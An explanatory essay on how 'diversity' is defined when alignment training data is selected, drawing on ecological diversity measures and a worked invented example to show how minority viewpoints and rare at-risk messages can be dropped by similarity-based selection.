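# Whose diversity counts when alignment training data is selected for diversity

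## How alignment data is selected and what "diverse" can mean

A large language model first learns from an enormous body of general text, in a stage called pretraining. The model can then continue almost any document, but it has no consistent way of responding to users. Developers therefore train it further on a much smaller set of examples of good behaviour, called the alignment training set. This set contains instructions with suitable responses, preferences between responses, and examples of how to handle dangerous requests.

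Developers usually have more candidate examples than they want to use. The full set of candidates is the pool, and the number they can keep is the budget. Many developers try to select a "diverse" set, often by measuring how much the examples differ in meaning and favouring those that differ most from the rest. Ecologists have disagreed since the 1940s about what should increase a measure of diversity, and the same disagreements apply to collections of text. A developer's definition of diversity can affect whether the selection includes a view that few people hold, or an unusual message to which a wrong reply could seriously harm someone.

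### What the sets contain and why developers cut them

Most leading AI companies keep their alignment training sets private. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published those for its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (2025) breaks them down by source. The chat model learned from 2,152,112 prompts with responses. More than a quarter of these are mathematics and programming, roughly 5% are safety examples, and about 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots. A second set has 259,922 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and about 10% of those prompts are safety examples.

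*Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reuses that second set to train models for Wolof, a West African language. It describes the safety pairs as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a cyberattack, but still answer harmless questions that contain alarming words. Two such requests can look much alike and need opposite responses, which is a problem for any method that discards examples because they resemble others.

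The Olmo team built this dataset's preference pairs without the human judgments that many alignment datasets use. For some pairs, the team took the preferred response from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. For others, GPT-4.1 judged the responses.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of selection methods for instruction data, give three reasons not to train on the whole pool. Selection can remove mislabelled or mismatched examples, it can favour hard and rare examples over easy and common ones, and it makes training cheaper. A smaller set can also produce a better model. In *Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026), subsets of 10,000 examples on mathematics, medicine and code beat the full pool in 12 of 18 comparisons. The Olmo team found that preference training does not improve steadily with more data, and they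 treated the size of the set as a setting to tune.

Qin and colleagues sort the methods by whether they select for the quality of each example, the diversity of the set, or an example's importance, meaning its effect on the model's performance. They add that most methods ignore bias and fairness, and that existing studies of data selection do not evaluate them. The Olmo experiments show how an average score can hide a loss. Adding safety examples to a basic mix for the chat model lowered its average over eight benchmarks, none of which tested safety, from 29.0 to 27.0. In the parallel experiment for the reasoning model, the average rose from 39.2 to 40.9. The Olmo team kept the safety examples, but a developer who went by the chat average alone would have left them out.

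Some selection follows explicit rules. The Olmo team filtered out or cut back requests for images and excessive greetings, and capped WildChat at 35% of the preference mix. They also discarded examples whose reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". Anyone can dispute that last rule because it is written down, whereas a rule based on distance can remove a viewpoint without naming it.

### From a text to a distance

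To measure the distance between two texts, a developer first turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to the text. Texts the model treats as alike get similar lists. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for software developers, describes embeddings of 1,536 or 3,072 numbers and includes "diversity measurement" among their common uses. The numbers work like coordinates on a map with many dimensions. In an example from *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), "dog" and "cat" are close together and "car" is further away, although "cat" and "car" differ by only one letter.

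The positions come from training. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), the dominant method starts from a pretrained language model and trains it to place texts that belong together closer and texts that do not farther apart. "Close" therefore means whatever the makers of the embedding model counted as belonging together, such as a question and the page that answers it. Texts by two people who disagree about a question may also end up close, because they are about the same question.

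Closeness is usually scored by cosine similarity, which *Measuring Data* (Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues, 2022) defines as the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the length of each vector. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance, here 0.04.

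A selection method can then use the scores directly. The method in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) goes through the candidates from most to least informative, skips any that is too similar to one it has already kept, and keeps at most 10% of the pool.

Such a score can barely distinguish between opposite opinions. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) used embeddings to place survey answers on rating scales. In one case, it compared an answer that began "Maybe. It depends" with five statements that ran from one end of the scale to the other. The correct statement, the middle one, scored highest, so the embedding had captured the difference in attitude, but all five similarities fell between 0.812 and 0.895. A method that skipped everything above 0.8 would have treated the answer as a repeat of both the most eager statement and the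 most reluctant one. This is a single illustrative case, though the paper reports that raw similarities between texts on one subject typically span only 0.05 to 0.10.

### Variety, balance and disparity

"Diverse" can also describe different patterns in the same data. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) call the word vague and overloaded in research on language, and they count 21 embedding-based measures of it. They separate its meanings using a scheme from Stirling's *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007). Stirling found the same three properties wherever people spoke of diversity, from ecology to energy supply. All three presuppose that someone has sorted the collection into types, each counted as one unit, as species are in ecology.

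Variety is the number of types. A training set with recipes, tax questions and poems has a variety of three, and adding travel advice makes it four.

Balance is how evenly the examples are spread across the types. A collection of fifty recipes and fifty tax questions is better balanced than one of ninety-five recipes and five tax questions, though both have a variety of two. A type's abundance is its share of the collection, so balance depends only on the abundances.

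Disparity is how different the types are from one another. For example, Stirling judges an ecological community of twenty kinds of beetle less diverse than one with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals.

More of any one of these means more diversity if everything else is equal, which it seldom is. Nguyen and Ploeger (2025), in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*, ask whether a bigger dataset is more diverse. More data generally increases diversity, or at least doesn't reduce it, if the measure counts types. If the measure is based on evenness, more data may not increase diversity and can worsen an existing imbalance.

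Disparity also affects variety and balance, because someone has to decide which differences are big enough to make a new type before counting the types. In Stirling's electricity example, "renewable energy" can be one type beside coal and nuclear power, or it can be split into wind, solar, hydro, tidal and so on, which increases variety. He thinks the choice generally depends on perspective and context. van Dam (2019), in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*, notes that variety can never exceed the number of types in the classification. If a developer's list of types has a single entry for "assisted dying", a dataset with one opinion on it and a dataset with five have the same variety.

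Su and colleagues describe three ways to define the types. A developer can use labels that came with the data (such as topic or language), group the embeddings into clusters by algorithm, or treat every text as its own type. The third way is convenient, but it makes variety equal to the number of texts and balance perfect by construction, so only disparity, the distances between embeddings, can distinguish sets of the same size.

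### Topics, wordings, viewpoints, people

Variety, balance and disparity still leave open what the types are types of. For alignment data there are at least four candidates.

A dataset can be diverse in its topics, covering both cooking and tax law, for example. It can be diverse in its wording, with the same request phrased as "How do I boil an egg?" and "what's the trick to hard-boiled eggs". It can be diverse in the viewpoints its texts express. "Assisted dying should be legal" and "Assisted dying should not be legal" contradict each other, though they share a topic and differ by only one word. It can also be diverse in the people who wrote the prompts, wrote the responses or judged which response was better.

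A dataset can easily be diverse in one of these senses and not in another. If a developer has a model rephrase one opinion a thousand times, the data contains a thousand wordings of a single viewpoint. If a developer recruits raters in fifty countries but has them judge only Python code, the raters are diverse but the data covers one topic. The Olmo 3 preference set covers many topics, and a good part of its prompts came from real users, but its judgements came from a handful of models.

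Researchers often measure one of the four and report the result under a broader name. Nguyen and Ploeger cite a study that used the term "instruction diversity" but measured only how much the instructions differed in meaning. They add that embeddings may work better for some topics and dialects than for others and can capture style as well as meaning, so a large distance does not always reflect the kind of difference a developer wants to measure. An average of pairwise similarities also does not show what is missing from a dataset.

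Recruiting diverse raters doesn't guarantee diverse viewpoints in the data either. If several raters label each example and the developer keeps only the majority's label, the minority's perspective is lost. Nguyen and Ploeger cite evidence of this for labeling hate speech, where one would expect people to differ, and for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which seems much more objective.

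### Minority viewpoints and rare safety-relevant cases

Two kinds of example are at particular risk of being dropped when a developer cuts down a pool of alignment data. Both are scarce, but the reasons for keeping them are different.

A minority viewpoint is a considered position that a smaller share of people hold. It may be even rarer in the data if those people write less online or seldom work as raters. The case for including it rests on representation, because the people who hold it use these models too, and a model trained only on the majority's answer may present a live dispute as settled. How much space it should get is debatable. It could be represented in proportion to its share of the population or equally with the majority view, or the only requirement could be that the model can state it well.

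A rare safety-relevant case is an uncommon kind of input on which a wrong response could do serious harm. Because it is a situation rather than an opinion, the number of examples is not a matter of fair representation. The right number depends on how many the model needs to recognise the situation and respond well, so such cases may need to be far more common in the training data than in users' messages. Near-repeats may also be worth including, since people hint at trouble in many slightly different ways.

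Selecting examples in proportion to the population might represent a minority view fairly but leave a model with almost no examples of emergencies to learn from. Guaranteeing one example of every type would include both, but a single example barely represents a view and is probably too little to teach the model a skill.

### An example pool

The different notions of diversity can be compared on one invented pool of 1,000 items of five types.

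| Type | Contents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cooking help | 600 |
| B | The majority view on assisted dying | 300 |
| C | A minority view on assisted dying | 60 |
| D | Messages about assisted dying from users who hint that they are at risk themselves | 30 |
| E | Garbled text | 10 |

The example works the same whichever side of the debate is in the majority. C is the minority viewpoint and D is the rare safety-relevant case. E is included because real pools contain rubbish, which is also rare.

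The similarities between types reflect topic. B and C have a similarity of 0.9, while B and D, and C and D, each have a similarity of 0.8. Every other pair of different types has a similarity of 0, and items of the same type have a similarity of 1. The distance between two types is 1 minus their similarity.

These numbers, like the items, are invented. The 0.9 between two opposed views is close to the top of the range in Vera Pichardo's example, so it is plausible for a general-purpose embedding. The zeros are a simplification, since real embedding models rarely give two texts a similarity of zero. A different way of judging similarity would give a different table for the same 1,000 items. Comparing the texts by the opinion they express would put B and C far apart, and comparing them by the kind of reply they call for would put D far from both.

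## Ecology's measures of diversity and the dispute over them

Most items in the example pool belong to one or two types, and the other types are rare. Ecologists find the same pattern in forests and on seabeds, and they disagree about how much the rare species should count. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, illustrates the disagreement with two imaginary communities of birds. The first has four species, but most of the birds belong to one. The second has three species in equal numbers. People who think every species is precious will call the first community more diverse, because it has one more species. People who care about balance will choose the second, and Leinster thinks neither side is wrong.

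### Species counts, Shannon and Simpson

The simplest measure is species richness, the number of species present, which is the same as Stirling's variety. The example pool has a richness of 5. That number would not change if a developer removed all but one of the 60 minority-view items and all but one of the 30 at-risk messages, because a type counts in full as long as one example remains.

Counting species is too crude for many purposes. Jost (2019), in *What do we mean by diversity*, gives the example of a butterfly community with one abundant species and nine extremely rare ones. In many ways it is more like a community with a single species than like one with ten equally common species. Biologists therefore wanted a measure that falls gradually as a species approaches extinction.

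One candidate came from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, published in 1948. Write pᵢ for the abundance of type i, so that cooking help has a p of 0.6, and Σ for a sum over all the types present. Shannon entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm. It measures how uncertain someone would be about the type of an item drawn at random. If every item belongs to one type, H is 0. For a fixed number of types, H is highest when they are equally common. The example pool has an H of 0.99.

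Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, proposed a measure that is easier to interpret. He squared the abundances and added them up:

λ = Σ pᵢ²

Simpson's λ is the probability that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same group. For the example pool it is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.0036 + 0.0009 + 0.0001, or 0.4546. Because λ rises as a community becomes more concentrated, ecologists often report 1 − λ instead, here 0.5454, and call it the Gini–Simpson index. Simpson compared his measure with a closely related one that the statistician Udny Yule had devised to study the vocabulary of authors.

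### Hurlbert's objection

Ecologists had so many diversity indices that Hurlbert, in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (1971), recommended abandoning the term. A diversity index is supposed to combine the number of species with the evenness of their abundances, so its inventor has to decide how much weight to give each. Hurlbert's main argument was that diversity had never had a single definition, and that there was no objective way to choose the weights and no prospect of finding one. Two indices could therefore rank the same communities differently, with nothing to show which was right. He concluded that communities have no natural order from less to more diverse.

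He also complained that ecologists had adopted Shannon's formula because of a loose analogy between letters on a page and animals in a community, and that nobody had explained what a value in "bits per individual" meant for the animals.

Hurlbert was equally impatient with critics who said Shannon entropy neglects rare species that are important to an ecosystem. He compared this to complaining that a tree's weight does not reflect the importance of its leaves. A species can be important without being abundant. His example was the fungus that causes chestnut blight, which accounts for very little of a forest's productivity but had a major influence on the forests of the eastern United States. He suggested measuring a species' importance separately, by adding up how much every species' productivity would change if that species were removed.

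This distinction applies to the at-risk messages, which make up 3% of the example pool. That figure doesn't measure the harm a wrong reply could do. Some indices give rare types more weight than other indices do, but any index calculated from abundances alone gives a rare emergency the same weight as equally rare rubbish. A developer who wants to keep the messages because of the possible harm has to supply information about that harm separately.

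Hurlbert proposed measuring specific properties, each with a clear meaning, instead of diversity. One is the probability that two different individuals chosen at random belong to different species, which is 0.546 for the example pool. Another is the expected number of species in a random sample of a given size, which is about 2.8 for ten items from the pool. He hoped that people would not give such quantities the "unhelpful label" of diversity.

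He also asked how many equally common species would give the same probability of a mixed pair as the real community. If the same individual can be drawn twice, the answer is 1/λ, or 2.20 for the example pool. Other ecologists used the same kind of question to defend the concept he wanted to drop.

### Effective numbers

Two years later Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that species richness, Shannon entropy and Simpson's index are all related to one general formula. In its present form, the formula gives the diversity of order q:

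D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The results are called Hill numbers. At q = 0, every type present contributes 1 to the sum, so D is species richness. At q = 2, D is 1/λ. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1, D approaches e^H, the exponential of Shannon entropy. As q approaches infinity, D approaches 1 divided by the abundance of the most common type.

Hill numbers are effective numbers, meaning that a community of S equally common species has a diversity of S, whatever the order. Jost (2006), in an article also called *Entropy and diversity*, explains how to convert other indices to this scale. The converted value is the number D of equally common species that would give the same index value as the real community. The Shannon entropy of D equally common species is ln D, so the example pool's 0.99 converts to e^0.99, or 2.69 with the unrounded entropy. The Gini–Simpson index of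 D equally common species is 1 − 1/D, so 0.5454 converts to 2.20.

Jost argues that biologists had confused diversity with its indices. The radius of a sphere is an index of its volume, but an engineer who uses the radius in an equation that calls for the volume will get a dangerously wrong answer. Shannon entropy is likewise an index of diversity, in his view the most useful one, but it measures uncertainty rather than diversity itself.

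The choice of measure matters most when species are lost. Leinster and Cobbold also argue for effective numbers in *Measuring diversity* (2012). In a talk on that work, they adapt an argument of Jost's to an island with 10,000 equally common species. A meteorite wipes out 90% of the species and leaves the rest untouched. The Gini–Simpson index falls from 0.9999 to 0.999, a drop of less than 0.1%. Shannon entropy falls from ln 10,000 to ln 1,000, a drop of 25%. Every Hill number falls from 10,000 to 1,000, a drop of 90%. A developer who monitored a large and varied dataset with the Gini–Simpson index could delete most of its types and see almost no change.

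Leinster gives a legal version of the problem, also adapted from Jost. An oil company plans to destroy all wildlife on 8 of 16 equally large islands that share no species, and each island has a diversity of 4. The effective number of species will fall from 64 to 32. Shannon entropy will fall from ln 64 to ln 32, which is 83% of the original value, so the company's lawyers can argue that 83% of the "diversity" will survive. The islands to be destroyed also have an entropy of ln 32, so the environmentalists' lawyers can argue that 83% will be lost. Both calculations are correct, but both are misleading because half of the species will disappear.

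Comparisons between collections have the same problem. Jost imagines 50 equally common bird species in Costa Rica and another 50 in Indonesia, with no species found in both places. Ecologists often measured the similarity of two such communities by dividing the average diversity of one community by the diversity of the two combined. With species counts the result is 0.5, the lowest possible value for two equally large communities. With Shannon entropy it is 0.85, and with the Gini–Simpson index it is 0.99, which suggests that the communities are nearly identical. Converting the indices to effective numbers gives 0.5 for all three.

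### What the order q does

Tuomisto (2017), in *Defining, measuring, and partitioning species diversity*, explains q in terms of averages. Each item in the collection gets a number equal to the abundance of its type. In the example pool, 600 items get 0.6, 300 get 0.3, and so on down to the 10 garbled texts, which get 0.01. Diversity is 1 divided by the average of these numbers, and q determines which kind of average to use.

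| Order q | Kind of average | Average abundance | Effective number of types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmonic mean | 0.200 | 5 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 0.372 | 2.69 |
| 2 | Arithmetic mean | 0.455 | 2.20 |
| Infinity | Largest value | 0.600 | 1.67 |

The harmonic mean is sensitive to small values, so rare types lower the average and raise the diversity. At order infinity, only the largest type matters. The pool's effective number of types therefore ranges from 5 to fewer than 2, depending on the order. If a developer deletes the 30 at-risk messages, diversity falls by 20% at order 0, 10% at order 1, 6% at order 2 and 3% at order infinity.

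Jost singles out q = 1 as the value at which the formula weighs each species exactly by its frequency, favouring neither rare nor common ones. Values below 1 favour rare species disproportionately, and values above 1 favour common ones. This makes q = 1 a good candidate for the default in ecology, but it is hardly neutral for a minority viewpoint, because a view that few texts express gets little weight when every text counts equally.

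Jost called the converted values "true diversities", which annoyed some ecologists. Tuomisto thinks they misread "true" as "best for any purpose". She compares the term to "true bugs", which refers to one order of insects rather than everything people call a bug. She is defending clear terminology, and her defence leaves open which q to use.

### Diversity profiles and why they cross

Ecologists can avoid choosing q by calculating diversity for every value of q and drawing the results as a curve, called a diversity profile. The curve never rises as q increases. It is flat if all species are equally common, and it drops steeply at low q if many are rare. Leinster's profile of the world's great apes starts at 8, the number of species, and falls almost immediately to just above 1, because 99.99% of great apes are human. The rarest species, the Tapanuli orangutan, has about 800 members. Its extinction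 would reduce diversity at q = 0 by an eighth but make no visible difference at q = 2.

If one community's profile lies above another's everywhere, the first community is more diverse at every order q. Often the profiles cross. Leinster and Cobbold plotted survey data on corals at the Caribbean island of Roatán for 1996 and 2005. The later survey found three fewer species, so diversity measured by richness had declined. The profiles cross at about q = 0.3, however, and from q = 1 upwards the 2005 community is more diverse by two to three effective species. The reef had lost some rare species, and the abundances of its species had become more even.

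Such disagreements are common. Leinster and Cobbold also examined data on seabed animals at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf, where the profiles cross for at least 53 of the 120 pairs of sites. An ecologist can reverse the ranking of any of those 53 pairs by choosing a different order. The choice matters less for one group of butterflies in Ecuador. The profiles for the forest canopy and the layer below it cross only at an order of about 3.1, so the lower layer is more diverse unless one cares mainly about dominant species.

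The diversity profiles of two training sets can cross in the same way. Suppose a developer builds a set from equal numbers of cooking items, majority-view items and minority-view items, which gives it a diversity of 3 at every order. The example pool has a diversity of 5 at q = 0 and 2.69 at q = 1, so the two profiles cross between those orders. The pool is more diverse by richness, but the new set is more diverse by Shannon or Simpson. The new set also has a far larger share of minority-view items, but no at-risk messages.

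Leinster and Cobbold present crossing profiles as the answer to Hurlbert. Two indices can rank communities differently because they correspond to different points on the profiles, and where the profiles cross shows how the communities differ. They also found that one of his proposed replacements, the expected number of species in a sample, can be calculated from Hill numbers of whole-number orders. They make the disagreement much easier to understand, but they concede his central point that communities have no single ranking. Anyone choosing one training set must still decide which part of the profile matters.

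### The case for plain counts and against single indices

Unlike more sophisticated measures, a plain count has the advantage that adding something common cannot lower it. Jost describes insects that grow up in distant lakes and suddenly emerge in huge numbers as flying adults. When they arrive in a new place, every measure with q above 0 can drop dramatically, although no species has disappeared. Jost thinks the drop accurately describes a community where most encounters are now between members of one species, but he says it shouldn't worry conservationists.

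Adding another 1,000 cooking items to the example pool lowers its order-2 diversity from 2.20 to 1.51. Richness stays at 5, and the pool still has 60 minority-view items and 30 at-risk messages. Their share has halved, which may or may not affect a model trained on the pool. For ecosystems, Jost advises looking at absolute abundances as well as diversity. This seems right for safety examples too, since the model needs enough of them to learn from.

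Jost also considers richness very useful for deciding which areas to conserve. In practice, though, richness is hard to measure because rare species are easy to miss. Researchers who collected butterflies at one site in the Amazon rainforest were still finding new species after ten years, and statisticians can only estimate how many remain unseen. Indices with a higher q are more stable in small samples because they depend less on rare species. Tuomisto objects to choosing a definition of diversity for that reason, arguing that its meaning should not depend on how hard it is to measure.

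Other critics object to relying on any one number. In 1975 the ecologist E. C. Pielou called it superstition to believe that a diversity index could provide a full understanding of a community. Leinster adds that with so many measures available, scientists may pick the one that supports the conclusion they want, deliberately or not, so he recommends publishing the whole profile.

The conversion to effective numbers is also disputed. Each added species raises the older indices by less than the one before, which Jost regards as a defect. Ricotta and Feoli (2024), in *Hill numbers everywhere*, call it only a "supposed weakness". Diminishing returns suit some purposes. Hurlbert noted that for an individual animal, a community with 100 equally common species may be little more complex than one with 10, because nearly all of the animal's random encounters are with other species in either case.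 The case for effective numbers is much stronger in the meteorite and oil company examples, where the question is how much has been lost.

### Differences between species

All the measures so far use only abundances, so they leave out how different the species are from one another, which Stirling calls disparity. Jost points out that, by these measures, five species of rat are as diverse as a rat, an armadillo, a manatee, a pangolin and a monkey, if the abundances match.

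In 1982 the statistician C. R. Rao proposed a measure that includes it. Let dᵢⱼ be the difference between types i and j, on a scale from 0 for identical types to 1 for types with nothing in common. Rao's quadratic entropy is

Q = Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of types. It is the average difference between two individuals drawn at random. If every pair of different types has a difference of 1, Q is the Gini–Simpson index, 0.545 for the example pool. With the topic similarities from the example, it falls to 0.496.

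In 1992, the conservation biologist Daniel Faith proposed a different measure, phylogenetic diversity, which adds up the lengths of the branches that connect a set of species on the evolutionary tree. A species with no close living relatives adds more to the total than one that recently split off from another species in the set. Jost gives the example of orchids of the genus *Teagueia* in eastern Ecuador, which have many species but low phylogenetic diversity because they evolved recently from common ancestors. Faith's measure doesn't include abundance, so a rare species with a long branch counts in full. If training data were selected by such a measure, rarity alone would not harm a minority view. But the two sides of one debate would be close together on a tree of topics, so adding the second side would increase the measured diversity by almost nothing.

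### From ordinariness to a formula

Leinster and Cobbold wanted a measure that takes similarity into account, lets the user set the balance between rare and common species (q), and gives an effective number. Rao's measure fixes that balance and isn't an effective number, and Faith's leaves out abundance.

They start with a similarity matrix Z, a table in which Zᵢⱼ is the similarity between types i and j, from 0 to 1. From it they calculate how ordinary each type is:

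(Zp)ᵢ = Σ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

where the sum runs over every type j. The ordinariness of a type is its average similarity to an item drawn at random from the whole collection. A type can be ordinary because it is common or because it resembles something common. The minority view in the example pool has an abundance of 0.06, but its ordinariness is 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.03, or 0.354. About three quarters of that comes from its similarity to the majority view.

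The next step is to average the ordinariness of all the items. The arithmetic mean is Σ pᵢ(Zp)ᵢ, which is 0.504 for the example pool. A high average means that most items are much like the others, so diversity is low. Dividing 1 by the average gives the diversity of order 2, here 1.98. This equals 1/(1 − Q), so Rao's measure, Q, can be converted directly into it.

As with Hill numbers, the other orders come from other kinds of average. Raise each ordinariness to the power q − 1, take the weighted mean, undo the power, and divide 1 by the result:

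D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

At q = 1 and infinity the formula again needs limits, and at infinity D is 1 divided by the greatest ordinariness of any type present. If all similarities between different types are 0, the ordinariness of each type is just its abundance, and the formula reduces to Hill's. At q = 0 it becomes

D = Σ pᵢ/(Zp)ᵢ

Each type now contributes the ratio of its abundance to its ordinariness. A type that resembles nothing else contributes 1, however rare it is. A rare type that closely resembles a common one contributes very little. (Machine-learning researchers have since devised another effective number based on similarities, the Vendi Score.)

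Accounting for similarity between species can reverse which of two communities ranks as more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold show this with counts of another group of Ecuadorian butterflies, in which six species appeared in the canopy and five in the layer below. If the measure treats all species as completely distinct, the canopy is more diverse, with 3.68 effective species at order 2 against 3.21. But 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to three species of a single genus. If two species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the canopy falls to 2.43 effective species and the lower layer only to 2.84. Leinster and Cobbold admit that they chose 0.5 arbitrarily.

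The formula also makes the result depend less on how the items are divided into types. Suppose a developer splits the pool's 600 cooking items into 300 on baking and 300 on frying. If similarities are ignored, the diversity of order infinity doubles from 1.67 to 3.33, even though the texts are the same. If baking and frying have a similarity of 0.9, the diversity rises only to 1.75. Leinster and Cobbold show the same effect with a species that biologists reclassify as two.

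### Measuring the example pool by topic

With the pool's topic similarities, the five types have the following values.

| Type | Abundance | Ordinariness | Contribution to order-0 diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking help | 0.60 | 0.600 | 1.000 |
| Majority view | 0.30 | 0.378 | 0.794 |
| Minority view | 0.06 | 0.354 | 0.169 |
| At-risk messages | 0.03 | 0.318 | 0.094 |
| Garbled text | 0.01 | 0.010 | 1.000 |

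The contributions add up to an order-0 diversity of 3.06, compared with 5 when similarities are ignored. The values for orders 1, 2 and infinity are 2.10, 1.98 and 1.67. The order-0 value is reasonable as a count of topics, because the pool consists of cooking, assisted dying and rubbish.

This number becomes a problem when a developer uses it to decide what to delete. The ten garbled texts add 1, the 60 minority-view items add 0.17 and the 30 at-risk messages add 0.09. If similarities are ignored, deleting the minority view reduces order-0 diversity from 5 to 4, a loss of 20%. With topic similarity, diversity falls only from 3.06 to 3.04, a loss of 0.7%. This drop is smaller than the minority view's own contribution because deleting it makes the majority view and the at-risk messages less ordinary, which raises their contributions. Deleting the at-risk messages lowers diversity by 0.9%,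 and deleting the garbled text lowers it by 33%.

A higher order doesn't protect the minority view either. At order 2, deleting its 60 items lowers diversity by 4.3%, while deleting 60 of the 300 majority-view items would lower it by 3.7%. In both cases, most of the drop occurs because cooking then makes up a larger share of the set. The drop therefore mostly reflects having fewer items about assisted dying, and only slightly reflects the loss of one side of the debate.

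### Who chooses the similarities

One objection is that the result depends on the numbers in the similarity matrix, which somebody has to choose. Leinster and Cobbold accept this and reply that diversity is subjective, since it depends on which characteristics one considers important. Their example is *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes malaria. Two strains look nearly identical if a researcher compares their whole genomes, so a collection of strains has very low diversity. But a researcher interested in antigens, the features that an immune system recognises, can compare only the part of the genome that determines them. The strains then look different, and the same collection is much more diverse.

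Ignoring similarities is still a choice about them. Leinster points out that it amounts to setting the similarity between any two different types to 0, which is an extreme assumption. For the example pool, it would mean that the two views on assisted dying have no more in common with each other than either has with a recipe.

This is a good answer for someone who knows which characteristics matter and can measure them, such as the malaria researcher, who knows which part of the genome to compare. But a developer who uses a general-purpose embedding adopts its makers' notion of similarity, and may never ask whether it suits a collection of opinions.

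Leinster offers a way to check a similarity value. If two types have a similarity of z, an equal mixture of them has a diversity of 2/(1 + z) at every order. If the views for and against assisted dying are assigned a similarity of 0.9, an evenly divided set of arguments contains 1.05 effective viewpoints, which few people would accept as a description of the debate. A similarity of 0.1 gives 1.82, which is much closer to what most people would mean by two opposing views.

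If the 1,000 items and their abundances stay the same but all similarities within the assisted-dying group are set to 0.1, the minority view's contribution to order-0 diversity rises from 0.17 to 0.65, and that of the at-risk messages rises from 0.09 to 0.45. Deleting the minority view then reduces diversity by 14%.

Even with a fixed embedding, a developer can choose how quickly similarity fades with distance. Leinster and Cobbold convert a distance d into a similarity with the formula Z = e^(−ud), where u sets that rate. Two texts at a distance of 0.1 have a similarity of 0.90 if u is 1 and 0.14 if u is 20. Leinster and Cobbold treat u, like q, as a choice of perspective and suggest plotting diversity against both.

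## What mathematics says a diversity-maximising set leaves out

An ecologist measures the diversity of a forest as it is, but a developer selecting training data can choose how much of each type to include in order to maximise the diversity score. A formula that ranks real forests sensibly can give odd results when used this way, because the highest-scoring mixture may be an extreme one that leaves out some types entirely.

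A theorem about Leinster and Cobbold's measures shows that a single mixture can maximise diversity at every q, even though two collections can swap ranks when q changes. A developer worried about rare types therefore cannot count on a low q to give a mixture that includes them.

### One best mixture for every order

For any fixed list of types and any symmetric similarity matrix, meaning that type i is as similar to type j as j is to i, some mixture of the types has the highest possible diversity at every order from 0 to infinity. This highest value is the same at every order, and any mixture that reaches it at one order above 0 reaches it at all the others. *A maximum entropy theorem with applications to the measurement of biodiversity* (Leinster, 2009) gave the first proof, and *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond* (Leinster and Meckes, 2015) gave a much simpler one.

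The proof uses ordinariness, a type's average similarity to the members of the collection. In the best mixture for an order between 0 and 1, all the types present must be equally ordinary, because otherwise moving a little abundance from the most ordinary type to the least ordinary one would increase the diversity. Every kind of average of their ordinariness then gives the same result, so the diversity profile is flat. Repeating the argument for orders closer and closer to 0 leads to a mixture with a flat profile that is also the best at order 0. No other profile starts higher, and profiles never rise as the order increases, so no other mixture is more diverse at any order.

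A low q therefore doesn't help the developer. If the best mixture contains none of a type, it still contains none when q falls from 2 to 0.1. Several mixtures can tie for best, but Leinster notes that almost every set of distances has only one best mixture. More mixtures can tie when q is 0. If the types have nothing in common, for example, the score at q = 0 is just the number of types present, so any mixture that includes them all scores the maximum.

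The theorem requires a symmetric similarity matrix. Leinster and Meckes give a counterexample with two types, in which the first has a similarity of 0.5 to the second but the second has a similarity of 0 to the first. The share of the first type that maximises diversity is 1/2 at order 2 and 1/3 at order infinity. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so most embedding-based methods meet this condition.

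### How a type ends up with nothing

Leinster and Meckes imagine a pond with one species of newt and two very similar species of frog. Equal thirds would make the pond two-thirds frog. If the two frog species were identical, the most diverse mixture would be half newt and a quarter of each frog. For their pond, the most diverse mixture falls between these two, at 47.8% newt and 26.1% of each frog.

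This result assumes a similarity of 0.9 between the frogs and 0.4 between the newt and each frog. The newt's ordinariness is 0.478 + 0.4 × 0.522 = 0.687. Each frog's is 0.261 + 0.9 × 0.261 + 0.4 × 0.478, which is also 0.687. The maximum diversity is therefore 1/0.687, or 1.46 effective species.

All three species survive in the pond, but that depends on how they are arranged. Suppose a dataset contains three positions on assisted dying: that it should be available to any adult who asks, that it should be available only to people who are terminally ill, and that it should be illegal. Let the middle position have a similarity of s to each of the others, and let the two outer positions have a similarity of t. Give each outer position an abundance of a and the middle one an abundance of m. The ordinariness of an outer position is

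a + ta + sm

and that of the middle position is

m + 2sa

Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

m/a = (1 + t − 2s)/(1 − s)

If 2s is greater than or equal to 1 + t, the right-hand side is zero or negative. An abundance can't be negative, so the abundance of the middle position, the compromise, is zero. With s = 0.8 and t = 0.4, 2s is 1.6 and 1 + t is 1.4, and the best mixture is (1/2, 0, 1/2). Its diversity is 1.43, compared with 1.29 for equal thirds at order 2. The middle position, though absent, has an average similarity of 0.8 to the collection, while the two remaining positions each have 0.7.

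This calculation doesn't take into account how common each view is in the pool. The compromise is left out because of its position, and would be left out even if most people held that view and most texts in the pool expressed it.

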